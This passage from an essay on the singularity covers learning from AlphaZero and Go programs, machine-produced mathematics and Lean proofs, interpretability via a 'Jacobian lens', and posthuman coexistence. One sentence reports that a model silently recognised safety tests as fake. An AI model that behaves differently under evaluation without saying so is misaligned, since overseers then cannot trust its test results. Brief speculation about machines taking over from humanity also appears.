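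A short story, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, makes fun of the idea that nobody is simply better than anyone else. Mr Humman, a chess player, won't admit that the town's champion, Mr Neumann, is stronger than he is. He thinks he is very good at one particular opening, and that Neumann is a jack of all trades and therefore master of none. apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (2025) quotes a passage in which a character named Tessa grants that a single rating simplifies matters. She says two players really do differ in many small skills, but these differences line up "in mostly the same direction" as the rating does.

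Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind described a similar pattern in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020). Among players of middling strength, strategies often beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. These circles become rarer closer to perfect play, so style matters less.

Kelly could fairly answer that chess players can be ranked so neatly because they all play the same game, unlike the animals he compares. But people also do well at many things that their ancestors never did. MIRI argues that the brain has no separate modules for marine engineering, particle physics and biochemistry, so people must use fairly general abilities for all three. A machine might have more of these abilities, and they would help it with planning and invention regardless of how well it did at other tasks, such as remembering where acorns are buried.

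Trade-offs also matter much less when one side has more resources. A modern phone takes better photographs than most digital cameras from 2000 and calculates faster than most computers from that year, although it isn't specialised for either task. A camera built today with equally good parts would probably take better photographs than the phone, which fits Kelly's argument. But human brains are more like the equipment from 2000, since they can't get larger or faster. So a mind could surpass people at everything that matters in a dispute with them, even if nobody could give either side a single score.

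### Which versions survive?

People can know some things about superhuman minds. For example, such a mind couldn't find a largest prime number, because there isn't one, and we can prove this without knowing how the mind thinks. Vinge didn't expect superhuman beings to compute effectively with infinite numbers or to discover the first cause of everything, though he no longer thought these things starkly impossible.

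A narrower version of the claim, that no unaided human could understand some superhuman concepts, may be true. Nobody can give a clear example, because a concept that could be explained to us would not qualify. But indirect evidence is possible. Suppose a superhuman mind taught an idea to many machines of different designs, and they all used it to make correct predictions that no one else could make. If the most capable people then studied the idea for decades with an honest and patient teacher and got nowhere, it would be reasonable to conclude that unaided humans cannot understand it.

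Vinge's mild claim, that a superhuman world would be less understandable than anything before it, does not depend on such concepts. It would be true if there were far more to learn than people had time for. It would also be true if nobody could find out what the most powerful minds wanted, because people could then predict little of what those minds would do, however well they understood the science.

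In practice, having too little time to understand a superhuman mind could leave people almost as badly off as cognitive closure, the inability to understand it at all. A government that had to accept or reject such a mind's plan within a week would benefit very little from knowing that its experts could understand the plan in forty years.

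## What have people learned from machines that outperform them?

Machines have been better at chess than any human since about 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match. Chess players have therefore had almost thirty years to learn from far stronger machines. They have mostly learned by using a program to find the best move in a particular position, which shows them what to play but not why.

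DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero only the rules of chess, and in 2017 it became stronger than any person by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the numbers inside the program, although it had never seen a human game. Many of these concepts appeared around the stage of training when its knowledge of openings developed fastest. So some chess ideas seem to come from the game itself, and any strong player is likely to find them.

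### Teaching world champions

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people lacked.

AlphaZero turns each position into a long list of numbers. To choose a move, it looks ahead along many lines of play and settles on one. The researchers compared the line it chose with worse lines that it had also considered, and searched for a pattern that was stronger in the chosen line all the way along. Let z⁺ and z⁻ be the program's numbers after the same number of moves in the chosen line and in a worse one. The researchers looked for a list of weights v, with most of the weights at zero, such that

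v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. If the plan was to avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. Each v represented one candidate concept. To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, they used positions where two advanced versions of the program disagreed about the best move.

This method finds a great many patterns, most of them familiar or useless, so the researchers filtered them. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20 per cent of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained this version on some of these positions and tested it on others, and only 2.4 per cent of the candidates passed. The researchers then kept a concept only if they could rebuild it more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1 per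 cent of those left, so 17 or 18 of every thousand candidates would get through both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or explained the concepts, and they counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

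| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25 per cent) | 24 of 51 (47 per cent) |

The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a good square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, where Black could push a pawn to drive it away, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour gets Black to push the pawn, which leaves Black's king less safe and makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen a few moves later. Most chess players can follow the idea once somebody points it out, but it is hard to think of.

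The researchers admit that their description may not fully capture what this puzzle has in common with others on the same concept. So the grandmasters may have learned to use an idea that nobody can state properly. People often do this. Most English speakers say "a big red bus" and never "a red big bus", but few could give the rule.

Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because so few people took part. The solutions may also have just encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves, and no comparison group studied other difficult positions instead. The researchers tested people only on concepts that a weaker program had already learned, so the experiment can't show whether AlphaZero has others that nobody could teach. Even after studying the solutions, some of the best players in the world missed more than half of the new puzzles.

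### Go after AlphaGo

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, and players still discuss it.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare each player's chance of winning after the actual move with the chance after the moves the program would have chosen. The professionals' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. They also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

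Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs may have encouraged players to give up traditional strategies and explore. The players clearly learned something from the programs, but the figures don't show how much they understood, because a professional who memorises a program's opening can play better moves whether or not she knows why they work.

People have since learned more about these programs' weaknesses. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, one of the best Go programs, using a trick that researchers had discovered by training another program to beat it. He drew KataGo's moves to other parts of the board while he slowly surrounded a large group of its stones, and it failed to respond to a danger that a good human player would have seen. Although the trick was found with a machine's help, Pelrine could understand it and use it on his own. So people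 may be able to understand a useful fact about a stronger player without understanding how it plays well.

### 722 manuscripts

Go players had years to absorb what AlphaGo did, but the change came much more suddenly for mathematicians. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. An unreleased OpenAI model had produced most of the work. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by the paid service ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI published only ten summaries of the model's reasoning.

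*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and, for 372 of them, claimed full solutions to 63 per cent and special cases of another 27 per cent. So the model failed on roughly nine problems out of ten, and OpenAI has not said which ones.

The best-known result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which is about a function that determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The function's important zeros all lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on the line down the middle, at 1/2. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the edges. The new 199-page paper rules out zeros above 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8, a quarter of the strip in total. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich,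 who wrote, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," referring to one of the highest honours in mathematics.

This paper came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported that 127 of the problems, about a third, had such proofs at release. Four days later, Leech and colleagues put the share at 42 per cent, probably because OpenAI was still adding proofs. They pointed out that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

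Mathematicians soon found mistakes. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because a wrong sign had ruined the argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the results without Lean proofs. A few withdrawals among 722 papers is not a bad record for new mathematics, but people have probably not read most of the papers closely enough to find all the errors.

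Opinions of the writing vary. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters much the same about some of the papers he saw. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, noticed that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better.

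Unreadable papers are weak evidence that the mathematics is beyond human understanding, because they may just be badly written. OpenAI itself describes the papers as raw research data and has promised to explain future results better. Nobody outside the company could question the model that wrote them, so mathematicians had only the papers to work from, whereas Vinge's Mark Twain had a patient guide to the twenty-first century.

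### Knowing that a proof is valid

The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of this claim, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, whereas the expression is 1. They asked ChatGPT to translate the proof into Lean, but it returned a correct proof using the right factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted it. The Lean proof is an excellent reason to believe the claim, but it doesn't support the argument that ChatGPT was asked to translate.

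Someone who sees the right factors also learns more than the claim itself. A square is never negative, so the sign depends only on x + 1, and she can see at once that the expression falls to zero at x = 1 and is negative below −1. Someone who knows only that Lean accepted the proof can be just as certain of the claim, but he would need a new proof for each of these other facts.

The same problem affects much harder mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It published a paper and a Lean proof, but Bastounis and colleagues found that the two differ. In one step, the paper says that controlling a function's rate of change requires four extra derivatives (rates of change of rates of change) of another function, while the nearest Lean versions require five because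 they use a different argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen expects the Lean code to be a correct solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. So mathematicians who study the paper may be learning an argument that no computer has checked.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. He borrows an example from the writer David Bessis. If you try to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points, your failure convinces you that it can't happen, an experience that a certificate from Lean doesn't give you.

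Mathematicians also relied on authority before they had computers, since nobody checks every theorem they use. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the company Axiom Math recently produced a Lean version of the enormous proof that classifies the finite simple groups. Axiom found 96 errors in 47 of the published papers, all minor and correctable. But those papers had authors who understood them, whereas there may at first be nobody who understands any of a machine's proof.

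Checking is also speeding up much faster than understanding, which is still limited by how fast people can read. In early September 2026, Anthropic's models took 11 days to write a checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, about 13 million lines of code. By November, Anthropic said the same job took 30 hours.

After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields Medal winners warned in an open letter that AI companies might close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 other mathematicians have signed it. The mathematician Daniel Litt is less worried about what machines will leave for people to do. He says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that "the job now is to try to understand things," and he thinks a much better machine wouldn't change that.

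OpenAI seems to accept that people will need help understanding its results. In late October it announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that certain problems are too hard for any algorithm to solve quickly. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the scientists who proposed the hypothesis have joined a group that will examine and explain the result. They are unusually well placed to work out why the hypothesis was wrong.

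### Reading a model from the inside

Besides a model's published output, people can study the reasoning it writes before it answers and the numbers inside it. However, OpenAI has reported that written reasoning is less readable in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026.

A language model converts text into lists of numbers and changes these lists in a series of layers. The last layer gives a score to every possible next word or piece of a word. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to know what the lists in the middle layers mean. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the numbers there affects the numbers in the last layer, at the same point in the text or later on. If h stands for the numbers in the middle layer, they calculated

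J = average of ∂h(final)/∂h

over a thousand texts. Averaging separates what the numbers generally dispose the model to say from what they happen to make it say in one text. Multiplying h by J and applying the model's usual last step then gives a list of words that the model is ready to use. They call this tool the Jacobian lens.

In one example, researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While the model wrote out the numbers, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the question nor the answer. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the situation as a test without saying so.

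The researchers call the patterns that the lens picks out the J-space. When they suppressed it, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with complex reasoning. An article by the AI company Hugging Face, Hugging Face's *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on a model that anyone can download. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache questioned the Anthropic team while the work was still under way, and the team changed its report partly in response, according to Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*

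The lens shows only a small part of what the model does. Most of the features the model represents lie outside the J-space, and in roughly the first third of the layers the lens produces mostly noise. Anthropic says most of the model's work, such as using correct grammar or recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space. But the part the lens shows is the most useful for understanding how the model solves a hard problem.

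This differs from the superhuman being Vinge imagined, which would have an ordinary self and get its best ideas from vast unconscious processing it couldn't explain. In Claude, the processing outside the J-space seems to handle mostly routine work, while difficult reasoning depends on patterns that people can partly read. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 is not a superhuman mind, and a more capable model might be organised differently.

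The lens also can't name an idea for which people have no word. It describes the model's state in the model's own vocabulary, which comes from human writing, and in its basic form it can name only concepts that fit into a single vocabulary item. At best, it could show some words related to the idea. Schut and colleagues' method could find such an idea because it doesn't need a name for what it finds, but the researchers would then have to work out what the idea is.

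### Games with an agreed winner

In all these fields, people can check whether the machine is right without understanding how it found the answer. AlphaZero wins its games, and Lean accepts or rejects a proof. The grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero's solutions because they had good reason to trust them. They also knew exactly what goal AlphaZero was built to pursue. If a superhuman mind proposed a new way to run the banks, people would have no known answer to check it against and might have to wait years to see whether it worked. They also might not know what the mind was trying to achieve.

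The machines also had a lot in common with the people who studied them. AlphaGo began by learning from human games, and language models learn mostly from human writing. OpenAI's mathematical results often build on human ideas. Scientific American reports that two of the most exciting results from August 2026 used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Leech and colleagues note that the Riemann paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The result still surprised experts. The number theorist Frank Calegari called it one that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH", the full Riemann hypothesis.

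AlphaZero depended on people much less, since it learned from the rules alone. But the rules of chess fit on a page, and its games were not completely different from human ones. Schut and colleagues counted the independent patterns that each set of games produced in one of AlphaZero's late layers, as a rough measure of how many concepts the games contained. They found 7,857 for human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, a difference of about 5 per cent. A mind that had learned from the whole physical world, with senses we lack, might share much less with us.

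The best students were also exceptional people. A club player would probably have learned little from AlphaZero's puzzles on her own, though she might learn the bishop's detour from a grandmaster who wrote about it. Most people also learn about human discoveries, such as Einstein's, through experts. Still, understanding what machines discover would depend on a few experts who could keep up, and on other people trusting them.

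Hanson thought superhuman minds could probably explain their concepts to us, and this evidence gives that view some support. A machine can far outperform people at a task and still have ideas that people can learn, sometimes from a handful of examples. But the evidence doesn't show that people could learn all of a machine's ideas, so it doesn't confirm the view, held by Deutsch among others, that people can understand anything that can be explained.

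No example yet supports Vinge's strong claim that people could never understand a superhuman world. By the end of November 2026, mathematicians had had the October papers for less than eight weeks, far too short a time to conclude that anything in them is beyond human understanding.

Vinge's milder claim, that such a world would be less understandable than anything before it, has better support. If one expert needs a month to understand one of the 372 results properly, 372 experts could finish the batch in a month. If OpenAI published a batch of that size every month, the experts would have no time for anything else. If it published one every week, they would have to leave more than three-quarters of the results unstudied, even if they could have understood any one of them.

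## Could the two populations share values and live together?

Even if experts somehow kept up with everything superhuman minds did, they might still hate it, just as a vegetarian can know exactly how a butcher works and still object. Vinge had wondered whether a mind that kept growing would still have any fellow-feeling for its earlier self. In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar argued that people who became posthuman would probably lose touch with much of what they had cared about, and that they and the people who stayed human would be unlikely to live together well.

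### What would a posthuman see in Jane Austen?

Agar accepts making people somewhat stronger or cleverer but objects to radical enhancement, which he defines in *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010), his summary of the book, as raising human abilities to levels that greatly exceed what is possible now. According to Blackford's *Destiny and Desire* (2021), Agar's examples of the present limits are Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and Jeanne Calment's 122-year life. A gene therapy would be moderate enhancement if it let an amateur run as fast as Olympic sprinters, and radical if it let her run as fast as cheetahs.

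The argument starts from what Agar calls species relativism, the view that members of one species can rightly value experiences that are worth nothing to members of another. In *Nicholas Agar's Humanity's End*, a review of Agar's book, Bronstein (2010) points out that chimpanzees take great joy in picking lice out of each other's hair, but few people do. Nick Bostrom had expected posthumans to keep enjoying chess and quantum physics. Agar sees no good reason to expect this, and Bronstein agrees.

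Agar gives a lifelong love of Jane Austen as one of his examples in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014). People care about her novels because of what they learn from them about human beings. A posthuman could presumably see at once why Mrs Bennet is worried about the house, but might find this no more absorbing than an adult finds a children's picture book. So Agar's posthumans could understand us well and still be estranged from us.

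He thinks being a posthuman or a chimpanzee is not objectively inferior to being human. But he values things like human marriage and human novels, and becoming either creature would be a mistake by the values he holds now.

### Growing up a second time

The usual reply is that everyone has already been through a change like this. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord point out that children want to climb trees and read comics, but most lose these interests as they grow up, and hardly any adults want them back. In *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* (2007), a pair of letters about an earlier article by Agar, Bostrom says that a chance to become posthuman can be good for an adult in much the way that a chance to grow up is good for an infant.

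Education is a similar case. Most people think a girl is right to leave her village to study medicine, even if she comes home with opinions that shock her grandmother and with little to say to her old friends.

Agar gave his fullest answer in a later book, *Truly Human Enhancement*. John Danaher, who wrote a series of blog posts on the book, explains in *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (2014) that Agar thinks radical enhancement would be a much more abrupt change than growing up. Children acquire abilities by practice, whereas someone might gain mathematical ability at once from an implant. Children also have parents who have already grown up and can stop them from making choices they will regret, but nobody has posthuman parents to do the same.

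Agar adds that people who expect to grow up have to treat their present plans as provisional. Parents don't let an eight-year-old join the army, however well he argues for it, because his adult self will know better. By the same reasoning, a man who expected to become posthuman at fifty ought to see marriage at thirty as a commitment he was not yet mature enough to make. If each enhanced self expected a further enhancement, his plans would never become final, a condition Danaher calls perpetual childhood.

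Danaher doesn't see why the change has to be abrupt. It could come in small steps, each strongly linked to the one before, and the first people to change could guide the rest. Agar replied in his letter that dementia can also come on gradually, and nobody thinks that makes it welcome. But dementia is bad because people end up with less than they had. To know whether enhancement is more like dementia or more like growing up, we would need to know how much of the old life survives it, which we can't infer from the speed of the change. Davies (2016), in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, doubts that people's values would change as severely as Agar predicts.

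Blackford notes that people don't generally want all their values to stay the same, and that they often choose to become someone with different values, as when they have children or join the army knowing it will change them. They can do this partly because they have met parents and soldiers and have some idea, perhaps a naive one, of what to expect. Radical enhancement would be more like a young person's trip abroad to "find herself", because she doesn't know what she will find. Blackford therefore recommends approaching it through moderate enhancement, with pauses to take stock.

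People may need posthuman abilities to fulfill some of the values they already hold. Bostrom calculates that if nobody died of disease, and other causes of death stayed the same, people would live for about a thousand years. Someone could want a life that long for ordinary human reasons, such as a wish to stay well and see how her great-great-grandchildren turn out.

The comparison with growing up works best as a defence of the person who changes, and tells us much less about how she will treat people who don't. In Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2007), an imaginary posthuman writes to people today and advises anyone who wants "to live and play on my level" to acquire new capacities. The posthuman sounds friendly, but is inviting readers to stop being the kind of people they are now.

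### Could posthumans be right to put themselves first?

Agar expects humans and posthumans to get on badly, for reasons that Bronstein summarises. If posthumans were as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees, humans would have little to offer them in return for fair treatment. People who expected to live for many centuries would also have more to lose by dying, and so more reason to test risky medicines on people with only decades left. The sociologist James Hughes hopes for a democracy in which humans, chimpanzees and posthumans would have common rights, but Agar points out that chimpanzees still don't have such rights.

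He also expects radical enhancement to create barriers to interbreeding, so that posthumans would become a separate species. Blackford doubts this. The barriers would be mainly psychological, and people who didn't age might mostly marry each other, much as rich people in Hollywood do. Modern humans had children with Neanderthals, so a long life expectancy seems unlikely to deter everyone.

A more disturbing possibility is that posthumans could be morally justified in sacrificing people. Many people think it acceptable to test a drug on mice to save children, because they believe a child has a higher moral status, meaning a stronger claim to protection for her own sake. Perhaps a posthuman would have a higher status than the child.

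The philosopher Allen Buchanan, who examined this worry in a 2009 article and in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), doubts that there is a moral status above personhood. On the view he favours, personhood is a threshold, and everyone who has the characteristics sufficient for being a person has the same moral status, just as everyone who meets the minimum height for a fairground ride has the same right to a seat, however tall they are. Enhancement could give a sheep the status of a person, but an enhanced person would already have it.

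Agar answers that moral status has risen with mental capacity, from stones to mice to people, so a further increase in capacity might well produce a higher status. We can't describe this status, just as mice couldn't have described ours. He fears that "post-persons", the beings who had it, could justifiably sacrifice people for great benefits to themselves as well as in emergencies, and he concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating them.

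His argument awkwardly resembles Vinge's. He predicts that there is a status above ours, says we cannot state what it is, and offers the step below as evidence. He also has only two earlier steps to extrapolate from. But Buchanan's threshold may be less secure than it looks. Perhaps people recognise no status above their own because they have never had to live alongside a being that might have one.

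Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, argues that Buchanan's reply fails, and outlines another reply that doesn't depend on ruling out beings of higher moral status. Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, suggests that enhancement could weaken a being's moral claims. People are vulnerable partly because they can't control their mental states, and enhanced beings probably could. A posthuman who could switch off grief might have less claim on our help after a bereavement than we do.

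Even if Buchanan is right that everyone has equal moral status, unenhanced people could still have fewer rights. A four-year-old matters as much as her mother, but she can't vote, sign a lease or refuse a vaccination. A posthuman government might likewise care deeply about humans and still ban them from driving. Posthumans might also be wrong about moral status, as slave owners were, and the fact that a stronger group was wrong has seldom protected the weaker one.

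So much would depend on how posthumans felt about us. Blackford worries that humans and posthumans might lose the spontaneous empathy people now have for one another, which could lead to hostility and civil strife. Hughes, who broadly favours enhancement, asks whether society should allow posthumans to remove their fellow-feeling for humans. Vinge had asked whether that feeling would survive as minds grew, whereas Hughes treats its survival as something people could decide in advance and perhaps enforce, at least while they still had the power to do so.

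### Children who inherit early

The roboticist Hans Moravec described the relationship more warmly in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected intelligent machines to be the children of our minds, if not of our bodies. They would work for us for a time, then seek their own fortunes while we, their aged parents, "silently fade away". He thought little need be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, took up the idea in a 1994 *Scientific American* article, "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?" He answered, "Yes, but they will be our children."

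Calling the machines children encourages people to feel towards them as parents do. Parents want their children to surpass them, and don't usually regard being outlived as a defeat. Machines that had learned from human books and teachers would have inherited something real from us. Someone who loved mathematics more than her own family line might be glad to leave the subject to machines that were better at it.

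Moravec compares humans to "aged parents" who silently fade away as their machine children take over. Most parents are old when their children inherit, but in a hard takeoff some of these "aged parents" would be thirty-year-olds with babies of their own and no plans to fade away. The comparison is easier to accept if the transition is so slow that everyone involved dies of other causes before it ends. In that case, it describes a peaceful succession and doesn't address whether the two populations could live together.

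Affection between parents and children also evolved. Human babies who attached themselves to the people feeding them did better than babies who didn't, and parents who cared for their babies had more descendants. A machine wouldn't have such feelings merely because it was our intellectual heir. Somebody would have to succeed in giving it those feelings. Agar mentions John Wyndham's novel *The Midwich Cuckoos*, in which women in an English village give birth to alien children with minds far beyond their own. The villagers bring up these children, who aren't related to them, and benefit very little from doing so.

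Even a machine that loved people might find their slowness trying. Minsky thought people could design mind-children that would think a million times faster than humans do. If a person took five seconds to answer a call from one of them, the wait would feel like about two months to the machine.

### Would our descendants be strangers anyway?

Hanson thinks people blame machines for changes in values that would happen without them. In essays from 2023, he argued that much of the fear of artificial intelligence is really fear of the future. Human values have changed a great deal over the past few centuries and will presumably keep changing. If we could meet our distant descendants, we would probably find them alien and dislike much of what they cared about, even if they were entirely human. Hanson regards artificial minds as descendants too, and sees no reason to hold them to a stricter standard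 than human ones.

The example of a Puritan from Boston in 1650 supports his case. She could learn what people there now do on Sunday mornings, and understanding it would make her feel worse. Her great-grandchildren began the change without any involvement from machines.

If Hanson is right, strange values are a poor objection to machines in particular, because people's descendants would normally come to hold values strange to them, with or without machines. The cut-off claim would then apply, at least as far as sympathy goes, to any sufficiently long stretch of history. This would ease worries that were only about machines, but anyone worried about the future in general could no longer hope to protect it by banning them.

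Hanson's comparison also leaves out the overlap between the two populations, and living together is a problem only because they would be alive at the same time. The Puritan died long before modern Bostonians were born, so she never had to ask them for a job or live under their laws. Each generation since hers brought up the next and argued with it, and most of the quarrels stayed within the family. If machines compressed a thousand years of such change into ten, people would meet the resulting strangers in person, with no intervening generations to soften the differences.

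### Who would leave?

The discussion so far has assumed two separate populations, but the commentators at the 1998 symposium didn't agree that there would be two. Blackford recalls that the physicist J. D. Bernal had already predicted in 1929 that humanity might split, with one part perfecting ordinary human life and the other "groping unsteadily beyond it". Kurzweil, by contrast, expects people in general to merge with their machines.

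Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, thought most of humanity wouldn't take part in a singularity. He argued that in real systems something always resists and slows a runaway process, and that if a small group did disappear from everyone else's view, the others would barely notice, though they might be envious. He expected contact between the two groups to concern physical matters, since the departing minority would still need supplies, as well as protection from outraged people who had stayed behind.

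Vinge disagreed only with this last part. Benford's minority has to stay on good terms with the people who supply its electricity, but Vinge thought the superhuman beings would soon have their own infrastructure and need nothing from anyone else. They would then have one less practical reason to treat the rest of us well.

Michael Nielsen compared the two sides to people and bacteria. Both have a fair claim to be the dominant form of life on Earth, and neither rules the other, because they mostly want different things. People even grow a fungus to make penicillin, and one could argue that this also serves the fungus. Superintelligent machines might similarly occupy a niche that people don't use and leave us in charge of the rest. Nielsen added that very intelligent beings may not want to run everything, noting that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president.

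Vinge liked the comparison and suggested that superhuman beings might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster. But he added that second- and third-rate superhumans might be stuck here with us. The example of bacteria also offers little reassurance about humans. Bacteria do well beside people because they are tiny, they breed in minutes, and no one can get rid of them all. Humans are large, reproduce slowly and favor flat land near water, so we have more in common with bison, which people nearly wiped out.

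In the email discussion that Finney and colleagues collect, Hal Finney imagined people growing apart even if no one left. Laboratories might produce new ideas far faster than society could absorb them. Some people would push ahead, some would hang back and others would try to hold everything together. He called this "social shear", after the force that makes layers of a material slide past each other. Hanson replied that this was nothing new. He argued that there have always been more ideas than people could put into practice, and that the rate at which society absorbs change has long limited growth.

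In the past, people at the front of a transition have needed those behind them. An inventor, for example, has had to wait for customers, suppliers and regulators to catch up. If machines could fill all these roles for each other, the people in front might no longer have to wait.

Whether the groups drift apart depends on how quickly new abilities spread compared with how quickly they grow. Anders Sandberg pointed out that many technologies begin with the rich and soon reach nearly everyone. In 1998 Swedes still had a word for the mobile phone that meant "yuppie's teddy bear", although a large share of the population owned one by then. Suppose the people in one street always get each enhancement five years before the people in the next. If abilities double every ten years, the first street stays about 40 per cent ahead, and the two streets could probably still live as neighbours. If abilities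 double every six months, the same five-year delay makes the people in the first street 1,024 times as capable as those in the second.

Vinge had streets like these in mind when he answered Sandberg. He guessed that geography would matter less than before, and that a poor, left-behind population might be scattered throughout the world, perhaps city block by city block, with acute social strains. This looks less like a departure than Benford's picture does, because the people left behind can still see the others.

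Many of the people who stay human wouldn't have chosen to. Bronstein objects that people who can't get cheap treatment for malaria are in no position to decide for or against becoming posthuman. Hughes thinks the answer is to give more people access to the technology, as with literacy and laptops. That would help those who want to change, but it would make those who don't an even smaller minority.

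### A chain of neighbours

Intelligence amplification could produce people whose abilities fall between those of the two populations. In a soft takeoff, some people would adopt each improvement at once, some after a few years and some never. If this produced twenty levels of ability, and people at each level could understand those one level above with effort on both sides, no one would be cut off from people at the adjacent levels.

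Languages have formed chains like this. Before schools and television spread the national languages, people in each village from Portugal to southern Italy could understand people in the next, although a fisherman from one end could not have talked to a fisherman from the other. As Latin became French, the speakers of the intermediate forms died before anyone needed them to interpret. The intermediates between the two populations would all be alive at the same time, so they could pass messages from one to the other.

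Passing a message down through the levels takes time, however. If each level needed a week to understand a decision and explain it to the level below, the news would take nineteen weeks to get from top to bottom. In a fast-changing world, the explanation would be out of date by the time it reached the people at the bottom. They would also have to trust nineteen people, any of whom might have misunderstood the message or had a reason to change it.

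Sympathy may weaken faster than meaning does. Suppose people at each level cared half as much about those just below as about themselves, and cared about everyone further down only because their neighbours did. After nineteen steps, someone at the top would give the interests of someone at the bottom less than one five-hundred-thousandth of the weight of their own. The calculation is crude, but affection does fade with each further connection. Most people would do a great deal for a sister, something for her husband, and nothing in particular for his cousin's friends.

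Those at the top might not need a chain of intermediaries to understand or care about those at the bottom. A mother understands her four-year-old without a ten-year-old's help, and people came to care about whales without help from a species halfway between the two. If those at the top cared this directly about people at the bottom, those people could be safe even though they understood little. The chain matters most to those at the bottom, who have no other way to find out what is going on or to make their objections heard.

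People who refused the first improvement would also depend on interpreters who had good reason to move up themselves. Someone at level ten who can explain level eleven to level nine can probably reach level eleven herself. If improvements were easy to get, the lowest improved levels would empty first, and the people who had refused would have no one just above them to ask. To prevent this, some people at every level would have to stay there as interpreters and keep turning down abilities that everyone they grew up with had accepted.

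## Why do some people say the singularity has already begun?

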